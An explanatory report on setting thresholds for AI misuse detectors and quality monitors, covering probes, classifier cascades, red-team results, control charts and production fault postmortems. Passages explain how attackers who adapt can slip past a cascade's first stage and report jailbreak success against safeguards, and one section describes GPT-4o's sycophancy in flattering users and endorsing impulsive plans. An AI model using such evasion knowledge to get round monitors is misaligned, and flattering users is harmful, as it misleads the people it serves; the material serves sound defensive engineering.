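Kramár and colleagues tested two versions of a larger probe that combined token scores differently. The version that used the single highest token score gave false alarms on 6.53% of long ordinary prompts, while the version that used averages over ten neighbouring tokens did so on 1.0%. Averaging also increased the share of long attacks that the probe missed from 0% to 5.19%, so part of the drop in false alarms came from lower sensitivity. The weighted test error, which counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily, still fell from 4.50% to 2.74%.

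Smoothing works better if the training takes account of when harm appears. Labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange often begins with harmless words. If half the training exchanges with a certain opening turn out to be harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening. Anthropic's training method avoids this by giving each token's error a weight proportional to

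e^(averaged score)

The scores are log-odds, so a score of 0 means a 50% probability of harm. A token with a score of −3 counts about 1/400 as much as one with a score of 3. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for giving a harmless opening a low score, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. Averaging and weighting each made the probe better at catching attacks, and using both worked best.

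### Combining detectors that make different mistakes

Suppose a company adds a second detector to the one in the running example, also with a separation of 3, and uses the average of the two scores. The gap between harmful and harmless exchanges is still 3. If the detectors' errors are unrelated, a harmless exchange that gets a high score from one will usually get an ordinary score from the other, so the average varies less than either score alone. With a correlation of ρ between the two scores, the standard deviation of the average is √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2), and its separation is

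3 ÷ √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

On 10 million exchanges a day, this gives:

| Correlation | Separation of the average | Detection rate with 10,000 false alarms a day | False alarms a day at a detection rate of 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.24 | 88% | 70 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 65% | 1,900 |
| 0.9 | 3.08 | 50% | 7,700 |
| 1 | 3 | 46% | 10,000 |

Adding a second detector whose errors are unrelated to the first's would cut false alarms by more than 99% without missing more incidents. If the two detectors' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the second detector removes less than a quarter of the false alarms.

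Adding a detector can reduce the share of harmful exchanges caught. If the second detector has a separation of only 2 and a correlation of 0.9 with the first, a plain average of their scores has a separation of 2.56 and catches 30% of harmful exchanges, compared with 46% for the first alone.

An engineer has to measure this correlation separately for harmless and harmful exchanges. On a test set with equal numbers of both, two detectors with a separation of 3 and unrelated errors would show a correlation of 0.69, only because both give higher scores to harmful exchanges.

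*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares such pairs on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. Combining two text classifiers, one about three times the size of the other, improved only modestly on the better one. Combining the larger classifier with a probe let through the fewest attacks, although the probe needs almost no compute. The scores of the probe and the classifier were also less correlated than those of the two classifiers. This is likely because the probe uses the activations of the model it guards, while both classifiers work from the text.

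Anthropic chose the weights for each pair using the same exchanges on which it reported the results, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they are. This probably matters little for the probe and the larger classifier, since equal weights did almost as well. The correlations come from attempted attacks, so they don't measure how often the probe and the classifier raise false alarms on the same harmless requests.

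### How a cascade works

A probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. By the estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. A company that wants to use both can save most of the cost with a cascade:

1. The cheap detector scores every exchange.
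2. If the score is below an escalation threshold, the exchange passes without further checks.
3. If it is above, the expensive detector examines the exchange, and a separate alarm threshold decides whether to raise an alarm.

A false alarm in the first stage uses a little computing time and doesn't affect the user, so the escalation threshold can be far lower than a threshold for refusing requests. Probes particularly suit this stage, because Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its classifiers did.

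But if the first stage misses a harmful exchange, the second stage never examines it. The rates of the two stages multiply:

overall detection rate = D₁ × D₂

overall false-alarm rate = F₁ × F₂

If the first stage catches 98% of incidents and the second catches 80% of those it receives, together they catch about 78%. Even a perfect second stage could not raise this above 98%. The same multiplication lowers the false-alarm rate. If the first stage escalates 5% of harmless exchanges and the second flags 1% of those, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.05%.

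D₂ and F₂ must be measured on exchanges that the first stage has escalated. Suppose the first stage is the detector in the running example, and the second stage averages that detector's score with a second detector's score, where the two have a correlation of 0.5. An escalation threshold of 1.6 sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, including 92 of the 100 harmful exchanges. The combined score would catch 65% of harmful exchanges if it were applied to all traffic. Multiplying that by the first stage's 92% gives 60%, but the cascade catches more than 64%, because most of the 8 harmful exchanges lost in the first stage would not have reached the alarm threshold anyway.

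OpenAI's cascades begin with a topic filter. In the one it described for ChatGPT agent in 2025, a fast classifier checks whether content concerns biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether it is dangerous. The filter caught 96.0% of biology-related content and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of dangerous content, which suggests that the two together would catch about 80% of dangerous biology content. This estimate is rough because the filter was tested on content resembling ordinary traffic, while the reasoning model was tested on difficult cases, including some that an earlier version had missed.

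The first stage of the similar cascade for GPT-5.3-Codex is a filter that catches more than 90% of content about cybersecurity. In a test on difficult cases, the second stage caught 77.8% of the prompts it should flag, with 37.1% precision, and 88.8% of the responses, with 24.1% precision, so most of its flags were false. OpenAI says it deliberately favoured a high detection rate over precision.

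### Google DeepMind's cascade

Kramár and colleagues let the first stage raise alarms by itself when its score is high enough. Their cascade has two thresholds on the probe's score s:

no alarm if s ≤ τ₁

ask a language model if τ₁ < s < τ₂

alarm if s ≥ τ₂

The language model decides only the cases in the middle, where the probe is least certain. The team got a better balance of cost and error by setting the two thresholds independently than by the simpler method of placing them at equal distances on either side of the probe's usual threshold, since the probe may be more reliable on one side than on the other. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model and costs more.

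When the cascade sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower weighted error than either the probe alone (2.64%) or Flash alone (2.04%). A version that used about a fiftieth of Flash's compute also had a lower error than Flash alone. Sending more cases to Flash reduced the error up to a point, then increased it. We would expect this if Flash makes mistakes on some cases that the probe confidently gets right.

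The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The team also plotted the cascades' results for many settings on the test data, so the best result may be partly due to luck. The results support using a cascade mainly because it saves a lot of computing without an obvious loss of accuracy. The evidence that it is more accurate than Flash is weaker.

The upper threshold, τ₂, needs care when incidents are rare, because the language model can't correct a false alarm that the probe raises by itself. In the running example, raising τ₂ from 3.09 to 4.26 would cut these false alarms from 10,000 a day to about 100.

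### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional classifiers are named after their "constitution", a set of written rules about what they should permit and block. A language model uses the rules to write harmful and harmless examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. An early prototype caught attacks well but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then greatly expanded the rules for permitted content, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. With a constitution about chemical weapons, the improved classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%. In an automated test, Claude blocked 95% of attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them.

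The second generation went through three designs, starting with the exchange classifier alone. Anthropic then put a classifier that uses about a third as much compute in front of it, which escalated roughly 10% of traffic. Together, the two stages use 1/3 + 0.1 ≈ 0.43 times the compute needed to run the exchange classifier on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The final design replaces the first stage with a probe, so almost all the remaining compute goes to the second stage.

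For escalated exchanges, the final design combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −4, the final score is 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−4) = 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15. A strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a suspicious probe score, even though the probe has slightly more weight.

Anthropic ran this system silently on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe found suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the four systems:

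| System | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses per thousand red-team queries | Refusal rate on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the drop in computing overhead, which Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports as about 1% for the final system. Staging accounts for only part of the reduction, because an updated second-stage classifier had cut the overhead threefold before the first stage was added.

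The final system refused slightly more queries than the two-stage cascade (0.050% against 0.036%), but red-teamers found fewer weaknesses in it. On 10 million exchanges a day, that would be 1,400 more refusals. The final system reaches a similar operating point with an eighth of the compute. These figures don't show that it offers a better trade-off between refusals and weaknesses, because lowering the two-stage cascade's threshold would also have produced more refusals and probably fewer weaknesses.

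Red-teamers also found very few serious weaknesses, meaning methods that get answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. They found one in about 198,000 queries to the final system and five in 569,000 to the two-stage cascade. If the two systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the final system would occur about half the time. There is better evidence that the second generation improved on the first. Red-teamers found eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries to the three newer systems and 13 in 695,000 to the older one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. However, the tests were not identical, because Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions during the series.

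None of these rates measures how often the detector would catch real misuse. The count of queries includes every failed experiment, so red-teamers who tried twice as many ideas for each success would halve the rate even if the detector stayed the same. Real misusers also differ from red-teamers in skill, persistence and what they ask for.

### Why the published refusal rates differ

The 2025 paper reports 0.38% for the first generation, about five times the 0.073% in the table, but the two figures describe versions of the same design with different thresholds. Sharma and colleagues chose thresholds that caught as many attacks as possible while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points to refusals on longer WildChat conversations. They allowed up to 5% false alarms on single requests. For the version in the table, Anthropic aimed for 0.1% on WildChat.

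The two rates also use different units. The 0.38% comes from 5,000 random conversations, which could each contain several queries, while the 0.073% is a share of queries. In a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points is 19 conversations, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 0.55 points. That range is too narrow for chance to explain the gap. The subject matter can't explain it either, because the 2025 classifiers refused more traffic, about 1.74%, when their rules covered a wider range of weapons. The stricter limit on false alarms is therefore the most likely cause.

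The size of the second generation's improvement depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct relative to 0.38%, but the drop is 32% relative to the 0.073% in the table. Anthropic also calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the false-alarm rate is somewhat lower than 0.05%.

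The thresholds set on WildChat produced fewer refusals on live traffic than intended. With a target of 0.1%, the first-generation detector refused 0.073% and the exchange classifier refused 0.038%. The two-stage cascade, whose second stage had the same target when used alone, refused 0.036%. WildChat thus overestimated the live rate by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8, possibly because its users ask more borderline questions than Claude's do. The factor varied so much between detectors that a company could not have corrected for it without running them on live traffic.

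### Users who adapt

Users who learn to evade a cascade's first stage lower its overall detection rate, because the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first escalates. In the running example, the first stage escalated 92% of harmful exchanges at a threshold of 1.6. If users reduced its separation from 3 to 2, it would escalate only 66% at the same threshold, and the cascade could not detect more than that even with a better second stage.

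Published tests suggest that skilled users can adapt to all of these systems. Experts working outside Anthropic's reward programme found ways past the two-stage cascade for most forbidden questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. In 2,151 hours of testing, red-teamers found 132 cases that the second stage of OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor should have blocked but did not. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

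Companies also adapt in response. OpenAI tests each new version of its safeguards against the attacks that earlier testing uncovered, and has added detectors that read activations. A retrained detector scores the same traffic differently, so every such improvement requires new thresholds.

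## Setting thresholds for malfunctions that develop over time

A malfunction that shows up only in a metric, such as the refusal rate, a quality score or the number of complaints, may move that metric very little. Suppose the service in the running example has a language model grade 10,000 random answers an hour, and 2% of them normally fail. A bug that raises the failure rate to 2.14% causes only about 1 in 15 of the failures, but it spoils 14,000 of the 10 million answers the service gives each day.

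If a bug persists, the metric will almost certainly cross the threshold eventually, so the detection delay is a more useful measure of a threshold than the detection rate. A threshold closer to the metric's usual value shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

Engineers measure both false alarms and detection delay with the average run length, which is the average number of readings up to the first alarm. It should be long while the service is healthy and short once a fault has begun. SAS, a statistical software company, lists three main methods for designing a chart, one of which is to choose settings that give the desired run lengths.

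### Shewhart charts

Walter Shewhart developed the simplest such chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s. Write x for the latest reading, μ for the metric's average in a healthy service and σ for its standard deviation. The rule is

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

alarm if z > 3 or z < −3

In the example, μ is 2% and σ is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points. The chart raises an alarm if the hourly failure rate goes above 2.42% or below 1.58%. The lower limit is useful because a sudden improvement may mean the grader has broken.

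If the readings follow a normal distribution, a healthy one falls outside these limits 0.27% of the time. The average run length is therefore 1 ÷ 0.0027 ≈ 370 readings. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives the same figure. With hourly readings, that means one false alarm about every 15 days on average.

The bug shifts the average by one standard deviation, to 2.14%. Each reading then has a 2.3% chance of crossing a limit, so an alarm takes 44 hours on average. By then the service has given about 26,000 bad answers.

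### Adding up small deviations

A Shewhart chart uses only the latest reading. Ten readings in a row that are each one standard deviation too high would be very unlikely in a healthy service, but none of them would raise an alarm. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds such deviations up. It keeps one sum for increases, U, and one for decreases, V:

new U = max(0, old U + z − k)

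new V = max(0, old V − z − k)

alarm if U > h or V > h

Subtracting k at every reading makes both sums tend back towards zero while the service is healthy. The sums can't go below zero, so a long good period doesn't delay the response to a later fault. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. Here is a short invented series with a bug that starts in hour 4:

| Hour | Failure rate | z | U |
|---|---|---|---|
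| 1 | 2.14% | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.86% | −1.0 | 0 (the sum would be −1.0) |
| 3 | 2.07% | 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| 4 | 2.14% | 1.0 | 0 + 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.21% | 1.5 | 0.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.07% | 0.5 | 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| 7 | 2.28% | 2.0 | 1.5 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.0 |
| 8 | 1.93% | −0.5 | 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.21% | 1.5 | 2.0 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.28% | 2.0 | 3.0 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
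| 11 | 2.07% | 0.5 | 4.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |
| 12 | 2.21% | 1.5 | 4.5 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 5.5, alarm |

The CUSUM raises an alarm at the ninth reading after the bug starts. No reading exceeds 2.28%, so the Shewhart chart never raises one. The CUSUM also shows roughly when the bug started. U was last at zero in hour 3, so an engineer would first check what the company changed around hour 4.

The choice of k follows from the likelihood ratio. If the target fault shifts the average by δ standard deviations, a reading z is e^(δz − δ²/2) times as probable with the fault as without it. The logarithm of this ratio is δ × (z − δ/2), so a CUSUM with k = δ/2 adds up the evidence for a shift of size δ. For δ = 1, a sum of 5 means the readings since the last zero are e⁵ ≈ 148 times as probable with the fault as without it.

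According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a CUSUM with k = δ/2 detects a shift of δ at least as fast as any other chart with the same average time between false alarms. George Moustakides rigorously proved this in 1986 for the delay when the shift begins at the worst possible moment.

### Comparing the two charts

Published tables give a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 an average run length of 465 readings without a fault and 10.4 after a shift of one standard deviation. SAS calculates such tables with a method that Goel and Wu published in 1971. An approximation by David Siegmund is accurate enough to check the figures by hand. For one of the two sums, it gives

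average run length ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ (2Δ²)

where Δ is the shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166. Without a shift, Δ = −0.5 and b = 6.166, which gives 938 readings for each sum, or 469 for both together. With a shift of 1, Δ = 0.5 and the result is 10.3.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart, three-sigma limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
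| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM has fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and detects small shifts about four times as fast. The Shewhart chart detects large shifts slightly faster because one extreme reading can trigger an alarm. A company can run both on the same metric, but together they give more false alarms than either does alone.

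Raising h by 1 multiplies the time between false alarms by about 2.7 but delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only two more readings.

Individual run lengths vary widely around the average. In a SigmaXL simulation, half of the healthy runs of a CUSUM had a false alarm within 255 readings. A new three-sigma chart has a 2.7% chance of a false alarm within its first ten readings, so an early false alarm doesn't prove that the limits are wrong.

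All these figures assume that readings are independent, but an AI service's metrics rarely are. Users ask different questions at night and at weekends, and busy hours tend to follow one another. If the correlation between consecutive readings were 0.5, a CUSUM with these settings would give false alarms more than ten times as often. Comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks removes the regular cycles, and the company can then choose h by running the chart on past data.

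### A thousand metrics at once

A company that monitors 20 metrics for each of 10 models on 5 kinds of hardware has 1,000 charts. If each chart has three-sigma limits and is read hourly, the charts will give an average of 1,000 × 0.0027 = 2.7 false alarms an hour, or about 65 a day. This average holds even if the metrics move together, though the false alarms then come in bursts.

One correction is to use stricter limits. To average one false alarm a day across 24,000 daily readings, a Shewhart chart needs limits of 4.1 standard deviations. The average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation then rises from 44 hours to 43 days. A CUSUM with h = 8.9 has the same false-alarm rate but detects the same shift after about 18 hours, so it suits large numbers of metrics much better.

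Grouping reduces the number of alarms in two ways. If one fault disturbs 40 metrics, the monitoring system can combine the 40 alarms into a single message. The company can also average related metrics before charting them. Averaging the readings of 25 servers with independent noise divides the noise by 5, so a fault that raises every server's reading by 0.2 standard deviations raises the average by one of its own standard deviations. But a fault that raises one server's reading by 5 standard deviations also raises the average by only one, even though the first reading on that server's own chart would almost certainly have raised an alarm.

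The third correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the usual procedure in 1995. For m metrics and a limit of q, it works as follows:

1. For each metric, calculate the p-value, the probability that a healthy service would give a reading at least this extreme.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
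3. Find the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most q × i ÷ m.
4. Raise alarms for the i metrics with the smallest p-values.

With 1,000 metrics and a limit of 10%, a metric that moves alone needs a p-value of 0.0001, or 3.9 standard deviations. If 20 metrics move together, 3.1 standard deviations is enough for each. The procedure is therefore more sensitive when a fault affects many metrics.

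The 10% limit applies to the false share of each hour's alarms, averaged over all hours, with hours without alarms counted as zero. Fewer than 90% of all alarms may therefore be real. Every alarm in a healthy hour is false, and if the metrics are independent, the procedure raises at least one alarm in 10% of healthy hours. If faults affect 1 hour in 1,000, engineers will see alarms in about 100 healthy hours for each faulty one. This is the same base-rate problem as for exchanges, applied to hours.

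### Google's burn-rate alerts

Control charts compare a metric with its own past. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of its workbook on site reliability engineering, instead compares it with a service-level objective (SLO), a promise to users such as having 99.9% of requests succeed over 30 days. The 0.1% allowed to fail is the error budget. The service in the running example handles 300 million exchanges in 30 days, so its error budget is 300,000 failures.

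The burn rate is the current error rate divided by the budgeted one. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts exactly 30 days, and in a total outage, with a burn rate of 1,000, it lasts 43 minutes. Since 30 days are 720 hours, the share of the budget that a service spends in a given period is

share spent = burn rate × hours ÷ 720

Google recommends calling an engineer immediately if a service spends 2% of its budget in one hour. Solving for the burn rate gives

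0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4

which is an error rate of 1.44%, or 6,000 failed exchanges in an hour. The same calculation gives the other thresholds:

| Budget spent | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | Call an engineer |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | Call an engineer |
| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | Open a ticket |

The alarm goes off only when the error rate exceeds the threshold in both the long window of one hour and the short window of five minutes. The long window filters out brief disturbances. Five minutes of 10% errors would exceed the 1.44% threshold in the short window, but the hourly average would be only 0.83%. The short window ends the alarm soon after a repair. After a total outage of ten minutes, the hourly average would stay above 1.44% for another 59 minutes, while the five-minute average would fall below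 it within five. A total outage would still trigger the alarm in less than a minute.

Google chose this rule after rejecting simpler ones. An alert that went off whenever errors reached 0.1% over ten minutes could do so 144 times a day in a service that still met its objective. During a total outage, an alert that required an hour of continuous errors would go off only after the service had used 140% of its monthly error budget.

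Burn rates work poorly for services that receive few requests. If a service receives 10 requests an hour, one failure produces an hourly error rate of 10%. With an allowed error rate of 0.1%, that is a burn rate of 100 (the workbook mistakenly gives 1,000). Google suggests sending artificial requests or combining related services for monitoring, but warns that a combined metric can hide the complete failure of one service.

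These alerts also miss any fault that fits within the budget. If the running example's error rate is normally 0.02% and a bug quadruples it to 0.08%, the burn rate is 0.8 and no alert goes off. On a Shewhart chart of the hourly error rate, the same bug would put the rate 27 standard deviations above normal if failures were independent. Missing the bug may be acceptable when it only causes failed requests, because the service still meets its reliability target. But a wrong answer returned without an error message doesn't count against the budget.

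### How long real faults lasted

Companies' own accounts show the difference between failed requests and bad answers. The dates below come from McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), written for Anthropic, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Anthropic's account of the Claude Code complaints, and a report by OpenAI (2026) on an outage:

| Fault | Began | First fix | Duration |
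|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 days |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 days |
| Claude picking the wrong tokens | August 25, 2025 | September 4 | 10 days |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | April 24, 2025 | April 27 | 3 days |
| Claude Code reasoning less by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 days |
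| Claude Code losing its earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 days |
| Claude Code told to write less | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 days |
| OpenAI outage | July 25, 2026, 1:59 am | 2:50 am | 51 minutes |

The outage was the only one of these faults that made requests fail outright. Later that night, it returned for 34 minutes because an automated deployment reapplied the faulty configuration. When errors on Claude Fable 5.2 rose in November 2026, Anthropic posted a fix six minutes after its first public notice, according to Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

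### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

The first bug of August 2025 sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long ones. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers raised that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

Anthropic had two sources of evidence about the bugs, user complaints and its own evaluations, which are sets of test tasks. It could not distinguish the first complaints, in early August, from normal variation in feedback. By late August, complaints were frequent and persistent enough for it to investigate. When they jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change, which seemed routine. The three bugs also caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause.

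The evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Whether a check can pick up the problem matters more than where the threshold is set. Suppose Anthropic had graded 10,000 live answers an hour, as in the running example, and 1 in 10 misrouted answers had failed the check. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the failure rate would have risen by 0.08 percentage points, or 0.57 standard deviations. A CUSUM would have taken about 29 hours to raise an alarm and a Shewhart chart about 129. If only 1 in 100 misrouted answers had failed, the CUSUM would have taken about 420 hours, hardly less than the usual 465 between false alarms, and no choice of h could have fixed that.

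Averages over all traffic also hid how badly the fault affected some users. If one of a user's requests went to a wrong server, the next one would probably go there too. The 0.8% of requests that were bad therefore fell heavily on a small group, whose complaints were a stronger signal than average answer quality. A metric that counts users with several bad answers in a row would detect this kind of fault better.

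Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback. Detailed user reports helped Anthropic isolate the bugs, according to its *Model output quality* (2025). The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and planned better tools for investigating feedback.

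InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Mike Hearn, who thought Anthropic was relying too much on evaluations and was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code before release. The results of such tests contain no noise if the code always gives the same output. But the bug that picked wrong tokens appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were on, so a simple test could easily have missed it.

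### A metric that moved the wrong way

An OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Some expert testers warned OpenAI before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

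An alarm on falling user ratings would not have helped, because people often like agreeable answers. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and thinks this probably contributed to the problem. A metric that rises with the fault needs an upper alarm threshold, but few companies would think to set one for user satisfaction.

After the release, OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days and concluded on Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let testers' concerns block a release even when the metrics look good. These changes make the release decision more sensitive to problems, but will probably also hold back some harmless updates.

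### Faults that affect only part of the traffic

Anthropic had similar trouble again in the spring of 2026, despite its new evaluations. Each of the three changes to Claude Code affected a different part of the traffic at a different time, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Neither the evaluations nor staff use reproduced the problems at first. Two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug during internal testing, and one of them suppressed it even when staff tried the public version. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality from the instruction to write less. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

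Anthropic lost customers because of the delays. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic now plans to gradually release changes that could reduce quality, observe them for longer and have more staff use the same version as customers. A gradual release also helps detection because users who don't yet have the change can be compared with those who do. Anything that affects both groups, such as a busy weekend, cancels out in the comparison.

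The decline in OpenAI's programming assistant Codex had no single cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation that began after users complained, although neither the main product metrics nor OpenAI's own use showed a problem. The team extended its feedback tool to trace complaints to the exact hardware that had produced the answer. It also trained models to predict how many users came back each hour from the hardware, software version, time of day and other factors. Tests on each type of hardware found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and the prediction models gave this finding some support, so OpenAI removed those machines. A separate bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

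Splitting the traffic also helped explain why OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins in their answers, as described in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI found that use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, but did not consider the increase especially alarming. After a larger rise with GPT-5.4, OpenAI ran a second analysis that split answers by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. OpenAI traced the behavior to a training reward for that personality and withdrew the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the same behavior.

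The first signal was large, so a more sensitive chart would not have helped. Nobody had decided how much of a harmless-looking habit was too much. The slow rise across versions also shows the danger of updating μ automatically. If a metric rises by a tenth of a standard deviation each week and the chart compares it only with the previous month, no reading looks unusual. A second chart with a fixed baseline from an older version avoids this.

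A fixed baseline doesn't help detect a fault that was already present when the company recorded the baseline. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters that Constantin reported would have looked normal on any chart whose baseline came from those months.

### Comparing outputs directly

Researchers have also developed tests that detect any change in a model's answers without needing a definition of a bad answer. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin published one, called model equality testing, in 2024. It collects answers to the same prompts from a reference copy of a model and from the service being tested. If answers from different sources resemble each other less than answers from the same source do, by more than chance would explain, the service is probably running something different. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found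 that answers from 11 of them differed statistically from those of Meta's published version.

Such a test could compare two kinds of hardware that are supposed to run the same model, which would make it suitable for detecting faults like Anthropic's in 2025. It can't distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones, so it will also raise alarms for deliberate changes that users would never notice. If a company repeats the test every hour for every model and type of hardware, the results need the same corrections as those from any other large set of monitors.

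A company needs to check the grader itself. At MagicSchool, an upgraded grading model made the quality score collapse in a day, although the answers had not changed. Any control chart would have raised an alarm, but it could not have shown whether the answers or the grader had changed. A company can tell the two apart by having the grader mark a fixed set of stored answers every day, since any change in those marks comes from the grader.

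## Deciding what an alarm triggers and who reviews it

An alarm can trigger anything from a log entry to a call to the police. Each response needs its own threshold, because a false alarm does almost no harm if it only adds a log entry but can send officers to an innocent person's home if it triggers a call.

The main responses, from mildest to most severe, are:

| Response | What happens | Who pays for a false alarm |
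|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system stores the exchange and its score | The user, slightly, because the company keeps the conversation |
| Automated second review | A larger model examines the exchange | The company, in computing time |
| Human review | An employee reads the exchange | The company in wages, the user in privacy |
| Fallback or refusal | A less capable model answers, or none does | The user, who gets a worse answer or no answer |
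| Account suspension | The user loses access | The user, and anyone who relies on that user's work |
| Report to authorities | Police or another agency investigates | The user, the user's family and the investigators |

A missed incident mostly hurts outsiders, such as the victims of a fraud, who have no say in where the company sets its thresholds.

Companies usually automate the mild responses and leave the severe ones to people. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes a system in which rules and thresholds trigger automated actions and reviews, while staff audit the automated systems and decide edge cases.

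### Three thresholds on a single score

The rule used earlier to choose one threshold can also set a separate threshold for each response. The company weighs how much worse a response is than the next milder one when the exchange is harmless against how much better it is when the exchange is harmful.

Suppose the company in the running example thinks that one useful second review justifies 10,000 needless ones, and that one correct refusal justifies 1,000 wrong ones. It considers a wrongful suspension as bad as a correct one is good. With 100,000 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 10 for a second review, 100 for a refusal and 100,000 for a suspension:

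| Response | Threshold | Harmless exchanges affected per day | Harmful exchanges affected per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated second review | 2.27 | 117,000 | 77 |
| Refusal | 3.04 | 12,000 | 49 |
| Suspension | 5.34 | 0.5 | 1 |

An exchange that scores 3.5 gets a second review and a refusal, but the user keeps their account. If the company suspended accounts after every refusal, it could lock out 12,000 innocent users a day.

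Even at the suspension threshold, about a third of suspensions would be wrong, and 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges would not lead to a suspension. A single score is too little evidence for such a severe response, so the company needs more before it suspends anyone.

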